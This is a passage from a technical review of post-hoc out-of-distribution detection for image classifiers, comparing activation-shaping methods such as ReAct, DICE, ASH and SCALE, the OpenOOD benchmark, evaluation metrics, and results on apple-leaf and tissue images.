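With a cap of 3, the example becomes (3, 3, 2, 1, 0), and the last layer computes the logits from these values. The cap is a percentile of the activations on familiar data. To choose the percentile without real unfamiliar images, Sun and colleagues tried seven values on images of random noise and kept the 90th, which had the lowest FPR95. The table shows this cap's effect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets.

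| Percentile | Cap | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

A cap that changes only 1% of activations on familiar images gives half of the improvement in FPR95 without reducing accuracy. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation. They found that the average activation is nearly the same from unit to unit on familiar images but varies much more on unfamiliar ones, where a few units respond very strongly. These units can produce large logits for unfamiliar objects, and the cap limits their influence.

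Their theory models each activation as a normally distributed value with negatives set to zero. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, a cap at c removes on average

σ φ(k) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ(k)], with k = (c − μ)/σ

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For μ = 0.5 and c = 1, this is 0.042 when σ = 0.5 and 0.198 when σ = 1. Doubling the spread makes the cap remove almost five times as much, and a longer right tail increases the amount further.

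The step from activations to logits is weaker. The proof assumes that each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues say that adding a constant to all the weights can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. But this adds the same multiple of the summed activations to every logit, which changes the energy score. The experiments did not rely on this adjustment, so the problem does not affect the measured gains.

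Sun and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar images produce such peaks because batch normalization rescales each unit by its mean and variance over the training data, which don't fit unfamiliar images. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of unfamiliar images, the peaks disappeared, and the AUROC on iNaturalist (photographs of plants) rose to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for plain energy. That test gives the detector an unrealistic advantage, since someone must already know which images are unfamiliar. Batch normalization can't be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalization showed similar peaks, and ReAct lowered their FPR95 by 23.5 and 14.7 points.

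### DICE: dropping weights that contribute little

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, left the activations alone and removed weights from the last layer:

1. For every unit and class, multiply the weight by the unit's activation and average this product over familiar data. The result is the unit's average contribution to that class.
2. Rank all the contributions across the whole layer and keep the weights with the largest ones.
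3. Set the other weights to zero and compute the logits.

Suppose one class has weights (1, −1, 2, 0.5, −2) and each unit's average activation on familiar inputs is 2. The contributions are (2, −2, 4, 1, −4), so keeping the two largest leaves the weights (1, 0, 2, 0, 0). This changes the class's logit for the example vector from 7.5 to 10. The pruned weights are the same for every input.

DICE's parameter is the share of weights to remove. Sun and Li chose it with noise images too, and settled on 70% for ImageNet and 90% for CIFAR. On ImageNet, DICE lowered the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 34.8%.

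The proposed explanation for DICE is that it reduces the variance of the logits. A logit is a sum of contributions, and if these are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances. Removing units that matter little for familiar images but fluctuate on unfamiliar ones therefore narrows the distribution of the logits, so fewer unfamiliar images reach a high score by chance. The average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images must also stay well separated. In a CIFAR-100 network, the gap between their average maximum logits grew from 6.67 to 7.28 when DICE removed 70% of the weights.

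Reducing variance does not by itself explain DICE's improvement, however. Dropping 70% of the weights at random raised the FPR95 on ImageNet to 76.3%, and dropping the 70% with the smallest absolute values lowered it only to 52.8%. Sun and Li point out that pruning by absolute value keeps large negative weights, which DICE removes. Removing only the 10% of weights with the lowest contributions brought the FPR95 down to 40.3%, more than three quarters of the full gain. With non-negative activations, a contribution can be negative only if its weight is negative, so most of DICE's benefit probably comes from discarding evidence against a class.

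### ASH: removing most activations

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute everything from the input's own activations, so their method (ASH) needs no statistics from training data. It sets the lowest p percent of the activations to zero and treats the rest in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged. Keeping the top two of the example gives (6, 3, 0, 0, 0).
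- ASH-B replaces each of them with the original total divided by the number kept, here 12/2 = 6, which gives (6, 6, 0, 0, 0).
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the total before pruning divided by the total after it. Here r = 12/9, so the factor is 3.79 and the result is (22.8, 11.4, 0, 0, 0).

On ImageNet, ASH-B worked best when it removed 65% of the activations, and ASH-S worked best when it removed 90%, which leaves about 205 of ResNet-50's 2,048. Djurisic and colleagues argue that large networks represent an image in more detail than classification needs, so a simplified version should still work. That explains why the network stays accurate after pruning, but not why detection improves.

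### SCALE: rescaling without removal

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation and a simpler method based on it, called SCALE. SCALE computes the same factor exp(r) as ASH-S but applies it to all the activations, so the example becomes (22.8, 11.4, 7.6, 3.8, 0). Its one parameter is the percentile above which activations count as the top ones in r.

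The factor r measures how evenly the activations are spread. If the top activations hold the entire total, r is 1. If all activations are equal and the top group is 10% of them, r is 10. The vector (3, 3, 2, 2, 2) is more even than the example but also sums to 12. For a class with all weights equal to 1 and an offset of 0, the logit is the sum of the activations.

| Method | Peaked vector | Logit | Even vector | Logit |
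|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (6, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 12 | (3, 3, 2, 2, 2) | 12 |
| ReAct, cap 3 | (3, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 9 | (3, 3, 2, 2, 2) | 12 |
| ASH-P, top two | (6, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 9 | (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 |
| ASH-B, top two | (6, 6, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | (6, 6, 0, 0, 0) | 12 |
| ASH-S, top two | (22.8, 11.4, 0, 0, 0) | 34.1 | (22.2, 22.2, 0, 0, 0) | 44.3 |
| SCALE, top two | (22.8, 11.4, 7.6, 3.8, 0) | 45.5 | (22.2, 22.2, 14.8, 14.8, 14.8) | 88.7 |

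If the even vector is familiar and the peaked one unfamiliar, as Sun and colleagues observed on ImageNet, ReAct and SCALE both rank them correctly. Pruning alone ranks them incorrectly because it removes more from the even vector. ASH-S ranks them correctly because its scaling factor outweighs the effect of pruning, but it separates them less than SCALE does.

Xu and colleagues make the general argument with the rectified normal model from the ReAct theory. They assume that the ratio of mean to standard deviation, μ/σ, is higher for familiar inputs. Under this assumption, for suitable percentiles, the top activations make up a smaller share of the total in familiar inputs, so r is larger. In their ImageNet experiment, scaling alone improved the AUROC up to about the 85th percentile, while pruning alone steadily lowered it.

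### The original ImageNet results

The ReAct, DICE and ASH papers all report results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures, after removing classes that overlap with ImageNet's. The ReAct and ASH papers also report results for the smaller MobileNetV2, and Djurisic and colleagues ran DICE on that network themselves, with and without ReAct. The SCALE row comes from a later rerun by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*. In that rerun, plain energy had an FPR95 of 57.5% on ResNet-50 and 58.9% on MobileNetV2.

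| Method | FPR95, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | FPR95, MobileNetV2 | AUROC, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4% | 86.2% | 62.4% | 84.9% |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 93.0% | 45.0% | 89.5% |
| DICE | 34.8% | 90.8% | 41.9% | 89.6% |
| DICE with ReAct | 27.3% | 93.4% | 31.6% | 92.7% |
| ASH-P | 50.3% | 89.0% | 57.2% | 87.3% |
| ASH-B | 22.7% | 95.1% | 35.7% | 92.1% |
| ASH-S | 22.8% | 95.1% | 38.7% | 91.0% |
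| SCALE | 21.9% | 95.3% | 34.3% | 92.5% |

These are large gains over plain energy, but on images that mostly look quite unlike the training classes. Xu and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5, which includes two near-OOD sets, whose classes resemble the training classes. The average AUROC on these two sets was 75.9% for energy, 77.4% for ReAct, 79.6% for ASH-S and 81.4% for SCALE. On the three far-OOD sets, the averages were 89.5%, 93.7%, 96.5% and 96.5%, in the same order. ReAct improves on energy by 4.2 points on far-OOD images but only 1.5 on near-OOD ones.

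Changing the activations can also change the predicted label. ReAct lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8% at the recommended cap, and DICE lowered it from 75.2% to 73.8%. Djurisic and colleagues report no noticeable loss of accuracy with ASH.

Xu and colleagues say that SCALE cannot change the predicted label, because multiplying every activation by the same number preserves the order of the logits. This is guaranteed only if all classes have the same offset b, since SCALE doesn't multiply the offsets. Suppose two classes receive 2.0 and 1.9 from the activations and have offsets of 0 and 0.2. Without scaling, the second class wins by 2.1 to 2.0. With a factor of 3.79, the logits become 7.58 and 7.40, and the first class wins.

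A system can avoid all of these losses by using the edited activations for the score and the original ones for the label, as Sun and colleagues note. This takes one extra pass through the last layer.

### Whether pruning really hurts

There is strong evidence that scaling helps. On ResNet-50, the FPR95 fell from 50.3% with ASH-P, which only prunes, to 22.8% with ASH-S, which also scales, although the two versions removed different shares of the activations. The evidence that pruning is harmful is weaker. In experiments by Djurisic and colleagues, pruning alone beat the plain energy score on all four out-of-distribution datasets with both networks, and on average in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments.

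The conflict may arise because Xu and colleagues consider only the total activation and ignore the weights. Removing a small activation also removes its negative contributions to some logits, which seems to be why DICE works.

ASH-B is even harder to fit into the theory. It leaves the total activation unchanged, so the two vectors in the table tie, yet it performs as well as ASH-S on ResNet-50. It gives all the surviving units the same value, which removes the peaks, as ReAct does. It also multiplies their total by r, which favors evenly spread activations, though less strongly than multiplying by exp(r) would. Any further benefit must come from which units survive and how the last layer weights them.

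### Moving the factor to the logits or the score

If the factor does most of the work, there is no need to touch the activations. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, revised in 2025, multiply the logits instead. Their factor is the square of r:

S(x) = log[exp(r² z_1) + … + exp(r² z_K)]

The factor r² is (12/9)² = 1.78 for the peaked vector and (12/6)² = 4 for the even one. Multiplying the logits by r² is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/r², so each input in effect gets its own temperature, which is lower when its activations are more even. The predicted label still comes from the original logits, so accuracy doesn't change.

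Logit Scaling's results are nearly identical to SCALE's. On OpenOOD with ResNet-50, SCALE's AUROC is higher by 0.01 points for near-OOD images and 0.06 points for far-OOD ones. With a DenseNet, Logit Scaling leads 97.4% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and 90.8% to 90.7% on CIFAR-100. Its practical advantage is that it preserves accuracy.

Catalyst multiplies the finished energy score by a factor, γ, computed from the values one step before the penultimate activations. In a convolutional network, each penultimate activation is the average of a grid of values, called a channel, that covers different parts of the image. The grids (0, 0, 0, 8) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, but the first has a higher maximum and a larger spread. Catalyst computes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel, caps it as ReAct does, and adds up the capped values to get γ. Hassan and colleagues choose the cap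 using familiar images with added noise.

| Network and training data | Energy | Energy × γ (mean) | Energy × γ (maximum) | Best earlier method | ReAct × γ (best statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 52.9% | 46.0% | 48.1% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.5% | 28.4% | 29.9% | 21.9% | 17.0% |

The table shows the average FPR95. The paper's reported reductions of 32.87%, 27.94% and 22.25% are relative to the best earlier method, so the ImageNet figure corresponds to a fall of 4.9 percentage points. In the same comparison, AUROC rose from 95.3% to 96.2%.

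Hassan and colleagues attribute the gains to information lost in averaging. The CIFAR results support this, since the maximum does much better than the mean. On ImageNet, though, the mean works slightly better than the maximum. The mean is just the ordinary penultimate activation, so the improvement there must come from using the same activations differently. The experiments covered only convolutional networks, and Catalyst barely improved on SCALE when CIFAR-100 images were the out-of-distribution inputs for a CIFAR-10 network.

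### When unfamiliar activations are the more even ones

ReAct's peaks and SCALE's ratio both reflect a tendency for unfamiliar inputs to have less even activations. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this in the four main OpenOOD setups, all of which use ResNets with non-negative activations. SCALE's condition, that μ/σ is higher for familiar inputs, failed in three of them.

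The CIFAR-10 network showed the opposite of the ImageNet pattern. The strongest activations were weaker in unfamiliar images than in familiar ones, and the weakest were stronger. Of the two example vectors, the even one now belongs to the unfamiliar image, and SCALE gives that image the higher score. AUROC therefore fell from 90.0% with energy to 85.2% with SCALE and 82.9% with ASH-S.

The condition still doesn't predict the outcome reliably. SCALE improved on energy in the other three setups, and the condition fails in three of the four, so it must fail in at least two where SCALE helped. The CIFAR-10 result also doesn't apply to every network trained on those images. Hassan and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 and tested it on other unfamiliar datasets. SCALE raised its AUROC from 94.2% to 96.2%, so the effect evidently depends on how the network was trained.

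Guglielmo and Masana propose Ranked Activation Shift, which doesn't depend on the direction of the difference. It sorts the activations of each familiar image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists to get a reference profile. It then replaces the largest activation of a new input with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the profile is (5, 3, 2, 1.5, 0.5), the vector (6, 3, 2, 1, 0) becomes (5, 3, 2, 1.5, 0.5), and (0, 1, 6, 2, 3) becomes (0.5, 1.5, 5, 2, 3). The method has no parameters to tune and needs only a small set of unlabeled familiar images. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 76.2% to 76.0%.

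After the replacement, every input has the same set of activation values, so the score ignores the length and evenness of the activations and depends only on which units rank high. Ranked Activation Shift is therefore almost the reverse of SCALE, and the two do well on different datasets. Evenness is a useful sign on ImageNet with ResNet-50, where SCALE reaches 90.4% and Ranked Activation Shift 86.6%. On CIFAR-10, evenness is misleading, and Ranked Activation Shift reaches 90.2%, slightly better than energy alone.

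Guglielmo and Masana tested the replacement separately where it lowers an activation and where it raises one. Each change alone gave a higher average AUROC than the energy score in all four setups. ReAct's explanation in terms of abnormally large activations is incomplete, since raising small ones also helps. With the full method on ImageNet, the gap between the mean energy scores of familiar and unfamiliar images shrank slightly, from about 4.9 to 4.4. The two groups still overlapped less, because the standard deviation of the scores fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for familiar images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for unfamiliar ones.

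### Negative activations and transformers

The ratio r makes sense only if no activation is negative. Many newer networks, including vision transformers, don't apply a ReLU at the end of the penultimate layer. Guglielmo and Masana list ten leading ImageNet models, only two of which guarantee non-negative activations there.

For the activations (6, 3, −2, −3, −3), the total is 1 and the top two sum to 9, so r = 0.11 and SCALE's factor is 1.12. If the last value is −6 instead, the total is −2 and r is −0.22, so the factor is 0.80 and shrinks the activations. r mostly reflects how nearly the positive and negative values cancel, so it is a poor measure of how even the activations are.

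The table gives average AUROCs over OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for four networks trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional, ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and only ResNet-50 has non-negative activations.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 76.8% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
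| DICE | 83.8% | 43.3% | 58.1% | 75.5% |
| ASH-P | 85.4% | 63.2% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 56.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.6% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

ASH-S falls from 89.7% on ResNet-50 to 22.7% on the transformer, where it ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one more than three times out of four. Guglielmo and Masana attribute this to the ratio, but ASH-P fails just as badly without using it, so the pruning itself must be the cause. When activations can be negative, the lowest values are no longer the weakest. ASH sets an activation of −5 to zero before one of 2, even though the −5 may affect the logits more.

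SCALE, which prunes nothing, reduces detection performance much less. It falls 3.7 points below energy on the transformer and beats energy on ConvNeXt-B, where energy scores very low. ReAct improves on energy for all four networks because capping large activations works whether or not other activations are negative.

Ranked Activation Shift does best on ConvNeXt-B and the transformer. The paper's claim that it outperforms every competitor in all but one of eight combinations of network and training data is true for FPR95, but by AUROC it leads in only five. The competing methods did have an advantage, because their parameters were tuned on held-out unfamiliar images.

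Logit Scaling was not among those competing methods. Djurisic and colleagues, who introduced it, tested it on eight ImageNet networks, including four transformers, and reported a substantially lower FPR95 than the previous best method across architectures, at a similar AUROC. Squaring r prevents a negative factor, but it also gives activation totals of 3 and −3 the same factor when the top activations are the same, so the evenness argument can't explain why the method would work on networks with negative activations.

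## The OpenOOD benchmark and how detectors should be compared

Most researchers who propose a score also choose the network, unfamiliar images and tuning procedure used to test it, so results are hard to compare across papers. For example, the energy score's average AUROC on ImageNet was 89.9% in Burapacheep and Li's tests but 71.3% for one network in the GEN paper. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common benchmark to replace such tests. The first version relied mostly on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR, with one training run per method. OpenOOD v1.5, whose final paper appeared in October 2024, expanded the ImageNet tests and repeated the smaller experiments three times.

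### Faults in earlier tests

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pairing of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Several papers used the resized images whose artifacts make detection trivial. Open-set recognition has essentially the same goal but had its own benchmarks, so researchers in the two fields rarely compared their methods with each other's.

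Another fault was tuning detectors on unfamiliar images from the test datasets, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN. Some "unfamiliar" datasets also contained familiar classes, so a detector that correctly scored those images as familiar was marked wrong. If a tenth of the unfamiliar set showed familiar classes and scored like the familiar images, a detector that separated everything else perfectly would have an AUROC of only 95%. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

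### Separate outliers for tuning and testing

OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside some out-of-distribution images for validation, and these share no classes with the out-of-distribution test images. It evaluates each method's possible settings on these images and a held-out in-distribution set, selects the setting with the highest AUROC, and then runs the method once on the test data.

| Training data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers |
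|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |

(ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet.)

The same rule applies to methods that train on outliers. The first version of OpenOOD broke it because some classes appeared in both the training and test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

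The separation between validation and test outliers is stricter for classes than for image sources. Each set of validation outliers comes from a collection that also supplies test images, so tuning can still fit a detector to that collection's general appearance. On ImageNet, the validation outliers come from a far-OOD source, so tuning may favor settings that work better on far-OOD images.

### Rankings that change with the training data

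The table gives average AUROCs for the eight main scores, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09% | 90.97% | 77.14% | 87.56% |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 87.96% | 74.75% | 89.47% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
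| Maximum logit | 87.52% | 91.10% | 76.46% | 89.57% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| DICE | 78.34% | 84.23% | 73.07% | 90.95% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |

ASH ranks first in both ImageNet columns and last in both CIFAR-10 columns, where it falls more than 12 points below the MSP. That gap is far larger than ASH's standard deviations across training runs, which were 1.0 and 2.6 points. The poor CIFAR-10 results are also consistent with Guglielmo and Masana's finding that unfamiliar images produced more even activations than familiar ones in a CIFAR-10 network.

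The differences among the simpler scores on CIFAR-10 are much less certain. The MSP, temperature scaling, energy and the maximum logit are within 0.6 points of each other in each column, and their standard deviations range from about 0.25 to 0.9 points. The ImageNet results come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much a new training run would change them.

OpenOOD also covers CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which makes eight columns in total. Of the eight scores compared, ASH comes first in four columns, temperature scaling in two, and energy and the maximum logit in one each. On near-OOD images for the 200-class subset, ASH is again below the MSP (82.4% against 83.3%), so its lead on near-OOD images doesn't extend even to all ImageNet classifiers.

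Scores that don't use the logits are just as inconsistent. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training activations, has the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 (90.6%) but falls five points below the MSP on near-OOD ImageNet images.

The large ImageNet gains are mostly on far-OOD images. Replacing the MSP with ASH cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 14.8% to 4.3% on far-OOD data, but only from 24.0% to 21.8% on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers designed their methods mainly around far-OOD datasets. The familiar images in these tests are also unaltered. When altered images of known classes are added to the familiar test set, most detectors lose more than ten points on near-OOD ImageNet data.

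Running time can matter too. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images. They found that the MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little to the network's normal running time, but they list ASH and KNN among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer.

OpenOOD also has a public leaderboard that accepts entries from other researchers. As of January 2026, its host page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), offered six rankings, four for the standard tests and two for tests that also include altered familiar images. The page's only news item was the June 2023 launch. In the 2024 paper, the highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix image augmentation. Papers on newer methods, such as Ranked Activation Shift, use the OpenOOD datasets but publish their own comparisons.

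### What AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 hide

Comparisons on a shared benchmark still miss whatever its measures leave out. OpenOOD reports AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of inputs flagged as positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that get flagged. A common way to compute AUPR is to lower the threshold past one positive at a time and average the precision at each step.

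Take the eight scores used earlier to introduce AUROC:

- familiar: 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60
- unfamiliar: 0.97, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40

If familiar inputs are the positives, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 77%. If unfamiliar inputs are the positives, counting starts from the lowest score, and the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 83%. The next table gives the results with ten familiar inputs at each familiar score instead of one.

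| Measure | 4 familiar, 4 unfamiliar | 40 familiar, 4 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75% | 75% |
| AUPR, familiar as positive | 77% | 97% |
| AUPR, unfamiliar as positive | 83% | 59% |

AUROC compares one in-distribution input with one out-of-distribution input at a time, so it ignores how common each group is. This is useful for comparing rankings, but *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when the groups have different base rates.

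AUPR depends on class balance, which in a benchmark depends on how many images each dataset happens to contain. OpenOOD tests 45,000 familiar ImageNet images against 49,000 unfamiliar ones from SSB-hard or 5,879 from NINCO. With unfamiliar images as positives, a random score would have an AUPR of about 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO. Readers therefore can't use AUPR to tell which dataset is harder unless they adjust for this difference.

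The threshold used for FPR95 depends on which inputs count as positives. If familiar inputs do, the threshold is the same for every unfamiliar dataset. OpenOOD instead treats unfamiliar inputs as positives, so the threshold changes from one unfamiliar dataset to the next. A deployed system can't adjust its threshold this way because no one knows in advance where its next unfamiliar input will come from.

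"Detection error" is similarly ambiguous. Liang and colleagues compute it at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that other papers report the lowest error over all thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of the task comes closer to what a user experiences. They define the objective as minimizing the open space risk:

risk = unfamiliar share accepted / (unfamiliar share accepted + familiar share accepted)

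When there are equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the risk is the proportion of accepted inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones has a risk of 0.50/1.45, or about 34%. But a detector can reach zero risk by accepting one familiar input in a thousand and rejecting everything else, so the risk is only useful alongside the false-alarm rate. OpenOOD reports the standard measures instead.

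### Measuring the room for a threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) to reward detectors that give in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs widely separated scores. For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better.

The area under the false-alarm curve equals 1 minus the average familiar score, and the area under the miss curve equals the average unfamiliar score. The whole measure therefore reduces to

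AUTC = [1 − (average familiar score − average unfamiliar score)] / 2

In the example, the averages are 0.860 and 0.643, so the AUTC is 39%. Squaring all eight scores improves it to 35%, although a threshold can still split the inputs in exactly the same ways. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations change the AUTC. The AUTC is therefore a poor way to compare, say, energy with the MSP, because energy scores must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the result depends on the rescaling.

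Their own experiment shows that the AUTC can favor the detector that makes more errors. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network with a modified last layer that estimates uncertainty, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUTC was 33.6% for ODIN and 26.4% for SNGP, which favors SNGP because lower is better. But when both detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, SNGP missed 14.1% of the unfamiliar ones and ODIN missed 4.3%.

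The more useful part of the experiment tests two thresholds, applying each one unchanged to every unfamiliar dataset. The first accepts 95% of familiar images. The second makes the false-alarm and miss rates equal on CIFAR-100, which is used only for validation.

| Detector and threshold | False alarms | Missed, Tiny ImageNet | Missed, LSUN | Missed, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 95% of familiar accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
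| ODIN, set with CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, 95% of familiar accepted | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, set with CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

For ODIN, the stricter threshold catches two thirds of the house numbers that the first one missed, but it also rejects almost one in five familiar images. AUROC shows neither effect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold for all test sets, using familiar data or separate validation outliers, and reporting both error rates at that threshold.

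### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

All of these comparisons use general photo collections. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested detectors on a classifier for apple-leaf disease. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, sorts leaf photographs into four diseases and a healthy class with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. The unfamiliar images were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROCs for two post-hoc scores and two methods that require further training.

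| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Energy | Separate sigmoid outputs | Energy after fine-tuning on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 93.8% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| Flowers102 | 41.5% | 40.4% | 79.4% | 95.2% |

Both post-hoc scores are near chance on cars and below it on flowers. Compared with the MSP, the energy score gains 3.4 points on cars and 0.2 on textures but loses 1.1 on flowers, though Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. The FPR95 is at least 94% for both scores on all three datasets. Shah doesn't state which group is positive, but the scores are almost useless at that threshold either way.

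For most methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, although Shah had expected cars to be an easy far-OOD case. People evidently can't reliably judge by eye which images a fine-tuned network will treat as different.

The output scores are at least partly responsible for the failure. Without retraining the network, Shah measured the distance from each flower image to the five nearest training images in its feature space and got an AUROC of 81%. The MSP did much worse, though Shah reports its AUROC on flowers as 58% in that comparison and 41.5% in the main results. These two figures add up to almost 100%, so one of them may come from a reversed score.

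Shah tested only two of the eight scores in the OpenOOD table, so the study can't show whether ASH or ReAct would have kept its ImageNet advantage. It does show that scores with AUROCs of 85% to 89% on far-OOD ImageNet data can fail on a new task even when the classifier works well on that task.

### Choosing a detector with a few labels

In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) found a similar failure in microscope images of tissue. They used CLIP without retraining it and added a linear layer to provide logits for the MSP and the energy score. The natural-image tests used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The tissue tests used five tissue types as the familiar data and three others as the unfamiliar data.

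| Test | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 87.9% | 98.5% | 93.1% |
| Textures | 94.6% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| Colorectal tissue | 29.9% | 43.6% | 79.6% |
| Colorectal tissue, other scanners and sites | 34.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| Gastric tissue | 40.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

The energy score beats the MSP in every row, as it does on photographs, but neither score remains useful on tissue. On the first colorectal set, both usually rate an unfamiliar tissue type as more familiar than a known one. The Mahalanobis score, which compares features with class averages, works much better there. On OpenOOD's ImageNet test, it was among the weakest post-hoc methods, with 55.4% on near-OOD data, but that test used a different network, so we can't attribute the change to the tissue alone.

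The reversal also depends on the network. With a larger version of CLIP, the worst detector on each tissue set had an AUROC of about 50%, so its scores were uninformative but not reversed.

SABRE tries to find out which detectors work before relying on them. It takes a small labeled sample from the new setting, normally 75 familiar and 75 unfamiliar images, and measures each detector's AUROC, A, on that sample. It then gives the detector the weight

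w = max(0, 2A − 1)

An AUROC of 80% gives a detector a weight of 0.6, and an AUROC of 50% or less gives it a weight of zero. For each new image, a language model chooses up to three of nine detectors to run, and SABRE averages their rescaled scores using these weights. Two more language-model agents summarize the evidence and manage the weights.

Wisell and Sekeh compared this system with simpler ones on the first colorectal set.

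| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest detector on its own | 1.0 | 79.9% |
| All nine, measured weights | 9.0 | 78.7% |
| Detectors picked at random, measured weights | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6% |

The labels account for the improvement, and the language model's choices do no better than random ones. The best single detector outperforms SABRE and needs only one run per image. Wisell and Sekeh object that nobody can identify that detector in advance, but the labeled sample would at least narrow the choice. This comparison omits the simplest option, which is to run only the detector with the highest AUROC on the sample.

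Fifty labels were enough to give all four reversed detectors a weight of zero, and SABRE's AUROC with that sample was 78.1%. The AUROC did not improve steadily with more labels, and with 200 it was 72.0%. If half of the 50 images are unfamiliar, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about six points. Fifty labels are therefore enough to separate a working detector from a clearly reversed one, but not to rank two good ones reliably.

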